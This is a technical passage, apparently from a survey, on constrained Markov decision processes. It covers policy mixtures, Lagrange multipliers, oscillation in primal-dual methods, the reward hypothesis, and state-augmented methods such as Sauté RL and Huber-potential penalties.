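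In the two-action problem, with a cap of 2 and G = 0.7, the average regret is at most 1.4/√T. This bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 19,600 rounds, but the hand calculation reaches that error after 160. The guarantee also requires smaller steps than those in the table. With the table's steps, average regret settles near 0.1, even though the actual error goes to zero.

Nobody knows λ\* beforehand, so Le and colleagues bound the overrun without it, apart from errors in learning and evaluation. An appendix lemma gives a bound of 2(C + ω)/M, where C is the largest possible value of the main objective and ω is the tolerance at which the algorithm stops. A higher cap tightens this bound, but the number of rounds they guarantee to be sufficient grows with M². (The theorem in the main text replaces C with a quantity that itself grows with M, so as printed its bound never goes to zero.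 The lemma does not have this problem.)

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) rejects the proofs of both Le and colleagues and Miryoosefi and colleagues, arguing that the return of an averaged policy need not equal the average of the individual policies' returns. This is true when action probabilities are averaged, but both groups draw one policy at the start of an episode, so the objection does not affect their mixtures.

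The objection does apply to a variant in the appendix of Le and colleagues' paper. This variant represents each policy by a list of weights that score the actions, averages the weights over all rounds, and returns the single policy that always takes the action with the best score. In the two-action problem, the average score would be 1 − λ̄ for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so the variant would return a policy that always takes the same action, which is the failure the mixture avoids.

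### Driving and navigation from stored data

Le and colleagues wanted to learn from stored records without trying out new policies, so they also had to estimate the reward and cost of every policy from data that other policies had produced.

The first test was an 8 × 8 grid with holes. The data came from 5,000 runs of a policy that often acted at random, and the new policy was allowed to fall into a hole with probability at most 0.1, about three quarters of the rate in the data. The mixture met this limit throughout and eventually did as well on the main objective as an agent trained online with no limit. The constraint therefore did not reduce performance on the main objective, so the test does not show whether the method can find an optimum that has to randomize.

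The second test used a simulated racing car that chose among 12 actions based on raw images. The data contained about 1,500 runs. The goal was to cover the track quickly with limits on braking and on distance from the center of the lane. Le and colleagues set each limit at 75% of the value for an agent trained without limits. The first few mixtures braked too much, but later ones met both limits and drove nearly as well as the unrestricted agent.

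Le and colleagues also trained single policies with fixed penalties over a grid of values. About 10% of these policies met both limits when trained with the main algorithm's learning method, and none did when trained with an older method that used a linear policy. The individual policies in the mixture almost always met both limits. In this problem, most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the search over multipliers, and a single policy from the mixture would probably have been good enough. The paper suggests choosing the best one by its estimated reward and cost. In the two-action problem, that would mean choosing action 2 and earning no reward.

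### ApproPO and the diversity constraint

Miryoosefi and colleagues' algorithm, ApproPO, can handle any constraint that requires a list of expected measurements to lie in a convex set. In each round, λ points away from the set, and the agent gets reward for moving its measurements the opposite way. After T rounds, the mixture's distance from the set exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most a term proportional to 1/√T, plus the errors of the learning algorithm and of the measurements. To maximize a reward as well, one can require a minimum reward and search for the highest minimum the agent can meet.

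If the goal is only to reach the set, the algorithm can use any policy with nonnegative reward in the current direction in each round, even if that policy isn't optimal. It first searches the policies it has already trained, which saves training time and means that the same policy can appear many times in the mixture.

The experiment compared ApproPO with the method of Tessler and colleagues on a small grid world in which the agent is a Mars rover. The rover had to cross the grid without hitting rocks, and random moves replaced 5% of the moves it chose. The discounted probability of hitting a rock could be at most 0.2. ApproPO also had to earn a reward of at least −0.17, slightly below what the other method had reached. In a second version, ApproPO had to spread its visits over the upper-right half of the grid, within a distance of 0.12 from a uniform distribution.

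Over 25 runs, both versions of ApproPO met the safety limit and reached about the same reward as Tessler and colleagues' method, after a similar number of samples (around 8,000 steps). Only the second version met the diversity constraint, which their method cannot express. The reward comparison slightly favors ApproPO, since its target came from the other method's result.

A mixture suits the diversity constraint because policies that take different routes can together cover the grid. But the constraint then holds only for the mixture as a whole, and a rover that draws one of these policies may follow much the same route every time.

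### What a mixture costs to store and to use

A mixture has to store every policy it might draw, which Lu and colleagues give as one of two reasons why mixtures are impractical. Each network in the rover experiment had only 8,704 parameters, but 19,600 of them would have about 170 million in total, and current networks are far larger.

With one budget, the final mixture need not store every trained policy, because some mixture of only two of them is at least as good as the equal mixture of all. A small linear program can find such a mixture from the policies' estimated rewards and costs. The result is only as reliable as those estimates, and the program tends to pick policies whose estimates are too favorable.

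Training can also take a lot of computation, because repeated play requires a nearly optimal policy in every round. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, showed that one policy update per round achieves almost the same rate of convergence. The guarantee still applies to the average over rounds, and they note that some examples fail to converge without averaging. They also point out that a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure can replace the mixture, but finding it requires knowing how much time each policy spends in each state, which is hard to work out for a car that steers from images.

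Lu and colleagues also object that the budget holds only on average over the draw. In the two-action problem, about three in ten of the stored policies always take action 1. If the agent draws again for every episode, the costs average out over many episodes. But if an operator draws one policy and installs it in a fleet of machines, there is about a 30% chance that every machine will exceed the budget in every run.

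The mixture differs most clearly from a stationary policy when the agent faces the two-action choice at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a discounted budget of 3. The stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.3 at each step has an expected cost of 3, with a standard deviation of about 1. The mixture has the same expected cost, but each run costs either 10 or 0.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that practitioners usually avoid mixtures by deploying the final policy and giving up the guarantee. In the hand calculation, the final policy's performance would depend on when training stops. In every cycle of ten rounds, the latest policy is over budget in three rounds and earns nothing in the other seven.

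## Why knowing the right penalty is not enough (2020 and 2021)

The training rounds of repeated play can locate the critical multiplier λ\*, even though the last policy is unreliable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls it tempting but "seriously flawed" to argue that an operator can therefore avoid mixtures by using those rounds only to find λ\* and then solving a single ordinary MDP with the reward r − λ\*c.

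### The tempting argument

A constrained MDP is equivalent to finding

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [ V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − B) ].

For a policy over budget, raising λ lowers the bracket without limit, so no such policy can attain the maximum. For a policy within budget, the bracket is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals V_r(π). The policy that maximizes this worst case is therefore the constrained optimum.

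*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows where the argument fails that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the search for λ\*. The argument starts from the fact that constrained MDPs have no duality gap, so taking the maximum and minimum in the opposite order gives the same value. The inner problem is then an ordinary MDP, and the outer problem is to minimize the dual function, which is easy because the function is convex.

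Reversing the order preserves the value but not the set of policies that attain it. Szepesvári refutes the argument using the fact that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every policy that maximizes the penalized reward at λ\* also solved the constrained problem, some deterministic policy would solve it. But in his left/right example, every deterministic policy can be suboptimal.

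In the two-action problem, an operator who knows that λ\* = 1 can work out the optimal reward, 0.3, but not which policy achieves it.

### A comparison with rock-paper-scissors

Szepesvári compares the situation to a game of rock-paper-scissors between Alice and Bob, in which the loser pays one forint. In equilibrium, both choose uniformly at random. If Alice knows that Bob is doing so, every strategy gives her expected winnings of zero, but only the uniform strategy prevents Bob from exploiting her. If she always played rock, for example, Bob could switch to paper and win every time.

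In a constrained MDP, Alice's strategy corresponds to the policy and Bob's to the multiplier. The Lagrangian for the two-action problem is p − λ(p − 0.3), where p is the probability of taking action 1:

| Policy | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Lowest value over all λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| p = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | no lower limit |

At λ = 1 the three policies have the same Lagrangian value. Only p = 0.3 keeps that value when λ changes, because its cost equals the budget and the penalty term is therefore zero. A policy solves the constrained problem only if it maximizes the Lagrangian at λ\* and no change in λ lowers its value. Checking the second condition means checking the budget, so the penalty does not remove the need for the constraint.

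### The constrained optima within the set of penalized optima

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state the relationship as a proposition. If Π\* is the set of policies that solve the constrained problem, and Π(λ\*) is the set of policies that maximize the Lagrangian at λ\*, then

Π\* ⊆ Π(λ\*).

Beutler and Ross's argument for one budget had already shown this, and it extends directly to several budgets. The inclusion identifies the constrained optimum if Π(λ\*) contains only one policy. If only a randomized policy solves the constrained problem, Π(λ\*) also contains a deterministic policy that doesn't solve it. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) identifies this difference between the two sets as the root cause of the difficulty in recovering an optimal policy from λ\*.

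How much λ\* narrows the search depends on the problem. In Luo and Pappas's transmitter problem, the critical penalty of 10 leaves only policies that transmit in 34.48% to 57.58% of slots. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example, λ\* does not rule out any policies.

### The monitoring problem

An agent moves between a place R0 and two regions, R1 and R2. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either region it can stay or return to R0. In the long run, it must spend at least a third of its time in each region and, subject to that, as much time as possible in R0. For each region, every step outside it costs 1, and the long-run average cost can be at most 2/3 per step.

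The two targets leave at most a third of the time for R0. The agent reaches that maximum by choosing between its two actions with equal probability in every state. After each step in R0, it spends an average of two steps in one of the other two regions, choosing each half the time.

Other probabilities also work. If the agent moves from R0 to R1 with probability a, it should leave R1 with probability a and leave R2 with probability 1 − a. If a were 0 or 1, an agent with a fixed starting state could not keep visiting both regions, so every stationary solution randomizes in all three states. That is one more state than Ross's bound allows for two budgets. The bound does not apply here because an agent that never leaves a region remains in whichever one it enters first, so the MDP is not unichain.

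If we replace the budgets with penalties λ₁ and λ₂ for time outside R1 and R2, then, apart from a constant, a step in R0 is worth 1, a step in R1 is worth λ₁ and a step in R2 is worth λ₂. The agent cannot stay in R0, so it can spend at most every other step there. If the better of R1 and R2 is worth more than R0, the agent should stay there. If it is worth less, the agent should alternate between it and R0.

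The table covers every case with λ₁ ≥ λ₂. The other cases follow by swapping the regions.

| Weights | What maximizes the penalized reward | Time in R0 | Time in R1 | Time in R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | alternating between R0 and R1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | returning to R0 every other step | 1/2 | 1/2 between R1 and R2 | (see R1) |
| λ₂ < λ₁ = 1 | spending no time in R2 | at most 1/2 | at least 1/2 | 0 |
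| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | staying in R1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | spending no time in R0 | 0 | all between R1 and R2 | (see R1) |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | every policy | any possible share | any possible share | any possible share |

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues leave out some of the ties, but those ties don't produce the optimum either. When the weights are equal and below 1, the regions share half of the agent's time, so at least one of them gets no more than a quarter. When the weights are equal and above 1, the agent can meet both targets in expectation by choosing a region with a coin toss and staying there. But it then spends no time in R0, where it could have spent a third of its time.

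The optimal constrained policy maximizes the penalized reward only when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Every step then earns the same reward wherever the agent is, so all policies tie, including one that never leaves R1. The dual function reaches its minimum, 1/3, at these values. This is also the largest share of time the agent can spend in R0 while meeting the constraints. Finding an optimal policy among those that tie still requires solving the original problem.

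The agent can also solve the monitoring problem without randomizing by repeating the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, which spends two of every six steps in each place. This is similar to Ross's round-robin policies. It requires memory, but the agent only needs to remember where it was one step earlier. In R1 or R2, it stays for one more step if it has just come from R0, and otherwise returns to R0. From R0, it goes to whichever of R1 and R2 it did not just leave.

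### Which variable should move slowly

Solving the penalized problem at λ\* fails, but Szepesvári argues that gradient methods can still find the constrained optimum if they adjust the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly. Most algorithms instead adjust the multiplier more slowly than the policy.

He compares the two choices in a noise-free simulation with one state and two actions. Restated in terms of cost, the simulation is the two-action problem with a budget of 0.5, so the solution is p = 0.5 and λ\* = 1. Each update moves p in proportion to 1 − λ and λ in proportion to p − 0.5. In one run, the step sizes at update k are 1/k for p and 1/√k for λ, and the other run swaps them.

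In both runs, only the slower variable converges. When the policy updates more slowly than the multiplier, p approaches 0.5. When the multiplier updates more slowly, λ approaches 1, but p keeps swinging between 0 and 1, the values for the two deterministic policies.

The two runs correspond to the two orders of taking the maximum and minimum in the tempting argument. If λ changes slowly, the policy becomes nearly optimal for each λ, so λ moves down the dual function toward its minimum. The best policy jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 at that minimum, so each time λ crosses it, p moves toward the other extreme. If p changes slowly, λ rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. The updates to p then raise the policy's worst-case value over λ, which is highest at the constrained optimum.

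A short calculation shows why the relative step sizes matter. With small fixed steps a for p and b for λ, the updates keep

(p − 0.5)²/a + (λ − 1)²/b

almost constant, as long as neither variable reaches a limit. The pair (p, λ) therefore moves around an ellipse, and p swings √(a/b) times as far as λ. At update 10,000, Szepesvári's step sizes make this ratio 1/10 with a slow policy and 10 with a slow multiplier. The ratio changes only with the fourth root of the number of updates, so even the better choice settles slowly. He calls the oscillations and slow convergence worrying for such a simple problem.

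According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers on learning constrained policies at two speeds, including Borkar's 2005 paper and the work of Tessler and colleagues, update the multiplier more slowly than the policy. One likely reason is that a slow multiplier allows any existing method for ordinary MDPs to train the policy and makes the analysis simpler. If the policy is the slower of the two, the method must change it gradually, because a method that solved each penalized problem outright would jump between deterministic policies.

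The simulation is good evidence against relying on the final policy when the multiplier is updated slowly, because one failure refutes a general guarantee. It is weaker evidence that updating the policy slowly works in larger problems. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of that approach and listed a proof as an open problem. Danskin's theorem, which motivates the approach, requires the worst multiplier λ for every policy to be finite, but it is infinite for a policy that is over budget.

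Oscillation also occurs in larger experiments. Szepesvári reports that Bohez and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated robots with a variant of Tessler and colleagues' method and found it could be highly unstable. They rescaled the multipliers to reduce the instability. They also trained one network for many budgets by giving it the budget as an input, which reduced the oscillations as a side effect.

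Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on the monitoring problem for 400,000 rounds of ten steps each, with a step size ten times larger for the policy than for the multipliers. Near the end of training, the probability of staying in R1 was still jumping between 0 and 1. After λ₁ passed 1, at about round 382,000, the policy took roughly 8,000 rounds to switch because it had to relearn what to do. Meanwhile the multiplier kept growing, which made the temporary violations larger. The time spent in R1 still met its target on average over the rounds. In 2026, Lu and colleagues also found oscillation in a two-action problem trained with natural policy gradient, a more advanced policy update.

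### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, is that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward. Szepesvári reads it in two ways, as advice that people will make the fastest research progress by concentrating on problems with one objective, and as a literal claim that one reward function is enough for any problem an agent might have to solve.

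Constrained MDPs are evidence against the literal claim, because in the left/right example and the monitoring problem, no weighted sum of reward and cost is maximized only by the optimal policy. Szepesvári still supports the research advice. Single-objective methods remain useful in constrained problems because they can improve the policy for the current weights while another rule adjusts those weights.

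His result excludes only ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions as the constrained one. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the state recorded too little. If the state in the monitoring problem includes the agent's previous place as well as its current one, the six-step cycle is a stationary deterministic policy, and a reward can single it out. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, do this for any stationary deterministic policy by giving +1 for the action it prescribes and −1 for any other.

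The same kind of reward works in the version of the two-action problem where the agent first sees a random number and takes action 1 only if the number is below 0.3.

This defence is correct but makes the hypothesis much less interesting, because the designer has to solve the constrained problem before writing the reward. If the connections between the three places changed, the time targets would still describe the goal, but the designer would have to work out a new cycle and a new reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, similarly object to defining goals as behavior, because the agent has little left to compute if the goal is already a policy.

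### Ranking all policies

A stricter test requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prefer this test because training in a complex environment seldom finds an exact optimum, so the reward should also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

They keep the states and actions fixed and consider Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They prove that such a reward can express a ranking based on several objectives only if some weighted sum of the objectives gives the same ranking. A constrained goal almost never meets this condition. Their version of such a goal ranks every policy within budget above every policy over budget. It then ranks those within budget by reward and those over budget by cost, lowest first.

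In the two-action problem with a budget of 0.3, this ranking puts p = 0.3 first, p = 0 below it and p = 1 last. Under any reward for the two actions, expected reward is linear in p, so p = 0.3 cannot be strictly better than both p = 0 and p = 1. Skalse and Abate list only a few exceptions, such as a budget that every policy meets.

A larger state can repair some failures of this kind. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a 2021 theorem by Abel and colleagues, which shows that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward can rank above all the others. In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. A policy's value is then the sum of two terms, one for the action it takes in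 each state. The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both of the others. Abel and colleagues later showed that adding information to the state resolves this example.

### Why a larger state does not repair the ranking

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a reward can represent. They start with preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

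- Completeness: the preferences compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: there are no cycles of preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

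The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. They guarantee a utility for every history, so the reward for each step can be the resulting increase in utility. This reward may depend on the whole history, but including the history in the state makes it Markovian. A larger state can therefore make up for a failure of the fifth axiom, but not of the first four.

A budget on expected cost violates independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, restated here in terms of cost, the agent chooses L or R twice and the budget is 0:

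| History | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | 1 |
| LR | 0 | 1 |
| RL | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | −1 |

An even mixture of RL and RR has an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0. It is better than LL, which is over budget. The ranking reverses if each of these two options is mixed evenly with RR. Both are then within budget, but the mixture of LL and RR has an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0, while the other has an expected reward of only 0.25.

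Haviv's example violates independence in the same way. From state y, action b is better than action a. But when the agent has an equal chance of entering chain 1 or reaching y, only a meets the limit, even though chain 1 is the same whichever action the agent chooses.

A budget violates continuity too. In the table, an even mixture of RL and RR is better than an even mixture of LR and RR, which has no reward but is within budget. LR alone is over budget and therefore worse than both. Any mixture of the best option with LR is over budget, however small the chance of LR, so no such mixture is exactly as good as the middle option. (The paper prints RR as the worst option, but RR is within budget. LR gives the intended result.)

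### Is a budget on expected cost a reasonable goal?

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal. Whether this counts against the hypothesis or against the constraint depends on how convincing the independence axiom is. They illustrate the axiom with someone who prefers an apple to a banana. If a coin toss gives this person chocolate on heads and a fruit on tails, they should still prefer the fruit to be an apple.

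This argument is persuasive for an agent that faces one run and bears its consequences, like the one in Haviv's state y. But when devices share a limit, a transmission by one uses capacity that another could have used, so the operator can have good reason to let the permitted cost of one run depend on the other runs.

The operator could also treat the whole fleet as one agent and include its total cost in the state. An ordinary reward can then penalize exceeding the shared limit, because the penalty depends on the realized total rather than an expectation. Abel and Ho describe related work from 2025 by Ávila Pires and colleagues, who add a "stock" to the decision problem to express goals such as keeping a return within a given range. But treating the fleet as one agent in this way changes the goal from limiting an expectation to limiting or penalizing realized totals, and the fleet's combined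 state may be far too large to use.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends that designers learn the five axioms and consider what they give up when they write a reward function. If they want a budget on expected cost, they have to give up either the independence axiom or the budget. A designer who keeps the budget can still train on ordinary rewards if the multipliers that weight them change while the agent acts, which is why Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state.

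## Making the multiplier part of the state (2021 to 2026)

Once the multiplier settles at λ\*, the agent cannot use the penalized reward to choose among the tied policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train one policy that takes both the state s and the multiplier λ as inputs, and they keep λ from settling by updating it while the agent is in use.

### Training over many multipliers

During training, the algorithm draws λ from a chosen range at the start of each episode and holds it fixed until the episode ends. It trains the policy on the reward r − λc, using any standard reinforcement learning method. If training succeeds, the network contains an optimal policy for every λ in the range.

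In use, λ starts at 0. The agent follows the policy for a block of n steps and then makes the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost in the block − B)),

where η is the step size. With several budgets, each has its own multiplier. The budget appears only in this update, so an operator can change B without retraining.

Suppose the agent faces the two-action problem at every step, with a budget of 0.3 on its long-run average cost. The trained policy takes action 1 if λ is below 1 and action 2 otherwise. With η = 1 and blocks of one step, the agent repeats the ten-round cycle from the hand calculation for repeated play, taking action 1 three times in every ten steps. Each round is now a step the agent takes instead of a policy added to a mixture, so a single run has an average cost of 0.3.

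Apart from the cutoff at zero, λ is η/n times the total cost so far in excess of the budget, so it serves as a memory of past overruns. In the monitoring problem, it tracks how far the agent has fallen behind its time target for a region. When λ is large enough, the agent switches to a behavior that reduces it. The cutoff limits how much credit the agent can save up by staying under budget.

This is close to the steering policies of Ross and of Ma and Makowski, which also choose between policies according to past costs. But those methods start from a few policies computed in advance, whereas the augmented network supplies a policy for every combination of multipliers. This is useful when there are several budgets and nobody knows which policies to combine.

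### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 1 of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues applies to long-run averages and to an agent that follows an exactly optimal policy for each λ. It assumes that

- some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget;
- the difference between cost and budget in any step is at most a constant G;
- the average cost in a block is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average cost of the policy used in that block.

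Then, with probability one, each long-run average cost is within its budget. The expected long-run average reward is at most ηG²/2 below the constrained optimum.

For one budget, the proof has two parts. Let gₖ be the average cost in block k minus the budget. Each update makes λₖ₊₁ at least λₖ + ηgₖ, so after K blocks the sum of the gₖ is at most λ_K/η, and the average overrun is at most λ_K/(ηK). This bound goes to zero if λ_K grows more slowly than K.

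Calvo-Fullana and colleagues rule out such growth by tracking the distance between λ and λ\*. For a shorter argument, suppose some policy's cost is below the budget by C, and average rewards differ by at most D between policies. A policy that is optimal for λ has at least as high a penalized reward as this one, so its cost exceeds the budget by at most D/λ − C. When λ is above D/C, this bound is negative, so the optimal policy's cost is under budget and λ tends to fall.

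For the reward, squaring the update gives

λₖ₊₁² ≤ λₖ² + 2ηλₖgₖ + η²G².

Because a square is never negative, summing over the blocks shows that the average of λₖgₖ is at least −ηG²/2. The policy in block k maximizes the Lagrangian at λₖ, and that maximum is at least the constrained optimum, so the expected reward in the block is at least the optimum plus λₖ times the expected gₖ. The expected reward, averaged over the blocks, is therefore at least the optimum minus ηG²/2.

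With m budgets, this argument needs G to bound the Euclidean norm of the vector of overruns. In the theorem, G bounds each overrun separately, so the same steps give a loss of up to mηG²/2.

In the two-action example, the agent loses nothing, although the bound allows a loss of 0.245. A smaller η tightens the bound but lengthens the initial overrun. With η = 0.01, λ takes 143 steps to rise from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses action 1 at every step, exceeding the budget by about 100 units in total. This overrun doesn't affect the long-run average. Starting λ near λ\* would avoid most of it, so an estimate of the critical multiplier is still useful.

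The theorem does not guarantee that the policy for any particular λ is nearly optimal, so an operator still can't stop the updates and keep the latest policy. Short stretches of a run can also go well over budget.

The third assumption is stronger than it looks, because it excludes mistakes that the agent cannot undo. Suppose we raise the limit in Haviv's example from 0.125 to 0.13, so that action a satisfies it with slack. In runs that enter chain 1, λ would still grow without bound and have no effect. The theorem does not apply, because a block spent in chain 1 averages 0.2, not the policy's expected 0.125.

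Even when the process can recover, a short block gives a biased estimate, because the agent starts the block wherever the previous policy left off. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a second version for blocks long enough to make this bias small. It has the same guarantee for the budgets, but a slightly larger loss of reward, and it needs a further technical condition on the shape of the dual function.

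### Three places and four regions

In the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the trained policy for 1,000 blocks of ten steps with η = 0.5. The agent's probability of staying in R1 kept jumping between 0 and 1. The agent didn't spend exactly a third of its time there in any block, but its average over all the blocks was a third, as required.

With these settings, λ₁ reaches 1 when the agent is 20 steps behind its target for R1. After 10,000 steps, a 20-step deficit is 0.2 percentage points of the agent's time.

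The policy switched in the same block in which λ₁ passed 1, whereas the primal-dual method had needed roughly 8,000 blocks. This is good evidence that storing the policies makes switching faster. It is weaker evidence about total effort, because the 1,000 blocks came after training, while the primal-dual method was learning throughout its 400,000. The primal-dual method also used a multiplier step 200 times smaller.

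A second experiment used a 10 × 10 square containing four regions, in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, respectively. Training took a million iterations of a standard policy gradient method. When one multiplier was large and the others were zero, the trained agent headed for the corresponding region. When two were large, it went to either of the two corresponding regions. In 100 runs of 200,000 steps, every run met all four targets, and on average the agent was well above them.

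The targets added up to only half of the agent's time, and the problem had no other reward to maximize. The experiment therefore supports the guarantee about constraints but doesn't test the one about reward.

### Storing the cost so far

If λ is a record of past costs, the agent could observe those costs directly. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, argue for this, on the grounds that a multiplier is not an intuitive measure of how close the agent is to violating its constraint. They add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at B, and after each step

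z ← (z − c)/γ,

where the division by the discount factor allows for the lower weight of later costs. Once z is negative, a large penalty replaces the ordinary reward at every step. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent cannot recover.

With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite value stays within budget in every run, but in practice the penalty has to be finite. Castellano and colleagues used the same state in small problems. Sootla and colleagues turned it into a wrapper around the simulator, so existing deep learning methods can be used for training without modification.

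They describe the guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues as similar to their own, since both hold with probability one. But the guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues limits a run's long-run average cost, which no finite overrun changes, while theirs limits the total cost at every moment. As with other every-run budgets, the agent doesn't need to randomize under their limit, but it gives up the extra reward that a randomized policy could earn under an expected-cost budget.

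Sootla and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright while limiting its time near an unsafe angle. They evaluated policies from five training runs on 100 episodes each. With all three learning algorithms they tried, every episode stayed within budget, while Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms exceeded it in some episodes.

Results on a double pendulum showed how an average can hide such episodes. The Lagrangian policies prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so they met the budget on average but had very uneven costs. The same kind of offsetting occurs in the left/right example.

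When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the double-pendulum policy, the policy left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. The results were weaker in a more complicated navigation task, where a few episodes still exceeded the budget. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training. Because the budget is the starting value of z, a single policy trained with random starting values can serve many budgets.

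*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) also adds the cost so far to the state, for episodes of fixed length. The penalty is λ times an episode's total cost, and it applies only if that total exceeds the budget. An infinite λ enforces the budget in every episode. The paper proves that a large enough finite λ keeps the expected cost within budget, but its formula for λ gives no finite value if some policy can use exactly the full budget in every episode.

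A policy can stay within budget without being optimal. In a single choice between two actions, action 1 always exceeds the budget of 0.3, so the charge is equivalent to a fixed penalty. Storing past costs doesn't help because the agent has none when it makes the choice.

### A fixed reward with a curved penalty

Over a long run, a fixed reward on a larger state can come close to the constrained optimum. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, prove this for an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities as it goes. They add the accumulated overrun z to the state. It starts at 0 and changes by c − B at each step, with rounding to a fine grid. The new reward is

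r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the overrun after the step and Φ is a Huber potential, a function that starts flat, then curves upward, then becomes a straight line:

- Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) for 0 < z ≤ W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) for z > W

The constant Λ is the steepest slope and W is the width of the curved part. For a run of T steps, Yu and colleagues set W = √T and Λ = 2/κ, where some policy is known to stay below the budget by κ. This makes Λ at least twice λ\*.

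When the agent adds up its rewards, the potentials cancel because the Φ(z′) subtracted at one step is added back as Φ(z) at the next. The total is the real reward minus Φ of the final overrun.

In the repeated two-action problem, action 2 stays below the budget by 0.3, so Λ = 2/0.3, or about 6.7. For a run of 10,000 steps, W = 100, and the penalty depends on the overrun as follows:

| Accumulated overrun z | Penalty per further unit of overrun |
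|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 1 |
| 50 | 3.3 |
| 100 or more | 6.7 |

Choosing action 1 instead of action 2 adds one unit of reward and one unit of overrun, so it is worthwhile until z reaches about 15. The algorithm plans in blocks of √T = 100 steps. This calculation omits its exploration bonus because the problem has no transitions to learn. The agent takes action 1 in 45 steps of the first block and 30 steps of every later block. It finishes with a reward of 3,015 and an overrun of 15 on a total budget of 3,000. For a million steps, the same calculation gives an overrun of 150 on a budget of 300,000.

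This is consistent with the earlier result about fixed penalties, which covers rewards that depend only on the original state and action. Here the same action in the same original state is attractive when z is low but not when z is high, so a deterministic policy on the larger state can take different actions on different visits to that original state.

Φ must be curved. If it were the straight line λz, the reward would be r − λ(c − B) for every z, which is the ordinary fixed penalty and gives the same all-or-nothing choices. With a curved Φ, the agent's best total cost in the example lies between those extremes.

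On the curved part, the slope of Φ is (Λ/W)z. The agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues would have this multiplier after the same overrun if it used a step size of Λ/W and blocks of one step, and never reached the cutoff at zero. The two methods therefore store much the same information, but the policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treats λ as constant when it chooses an action, while the agent of Yu and colleagues takes into account how each action will change z when it plans ahead. Yu and colleagues' agent can also build up unlimited credit, because z can be negative.

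### Why the fixed reward makes learning easier

Yu and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost compared with always following the best stationary policy, and total violation, the sum of c − B over the run. They prove that, with high probability, both grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on that rate for both at once. Earlier efficient methods for the same class of problems had bounds of order T^(2/3). At a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, although the bounds' constant factors also matter.

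A primal-dual method changes the reward, and therefore the value of each state, whenever it updates the multiplier. The analysis must account for these changes as well as errors in the estimated transitions. A fixed reward removes the changes caused by the multiplier. The agent also doesn't need to learn how z changes, because it knows the costs and can calculate the next z exactly. The linear part of Φ keeps the reward at each step bounded, which a purely quadratic penalty would not do.

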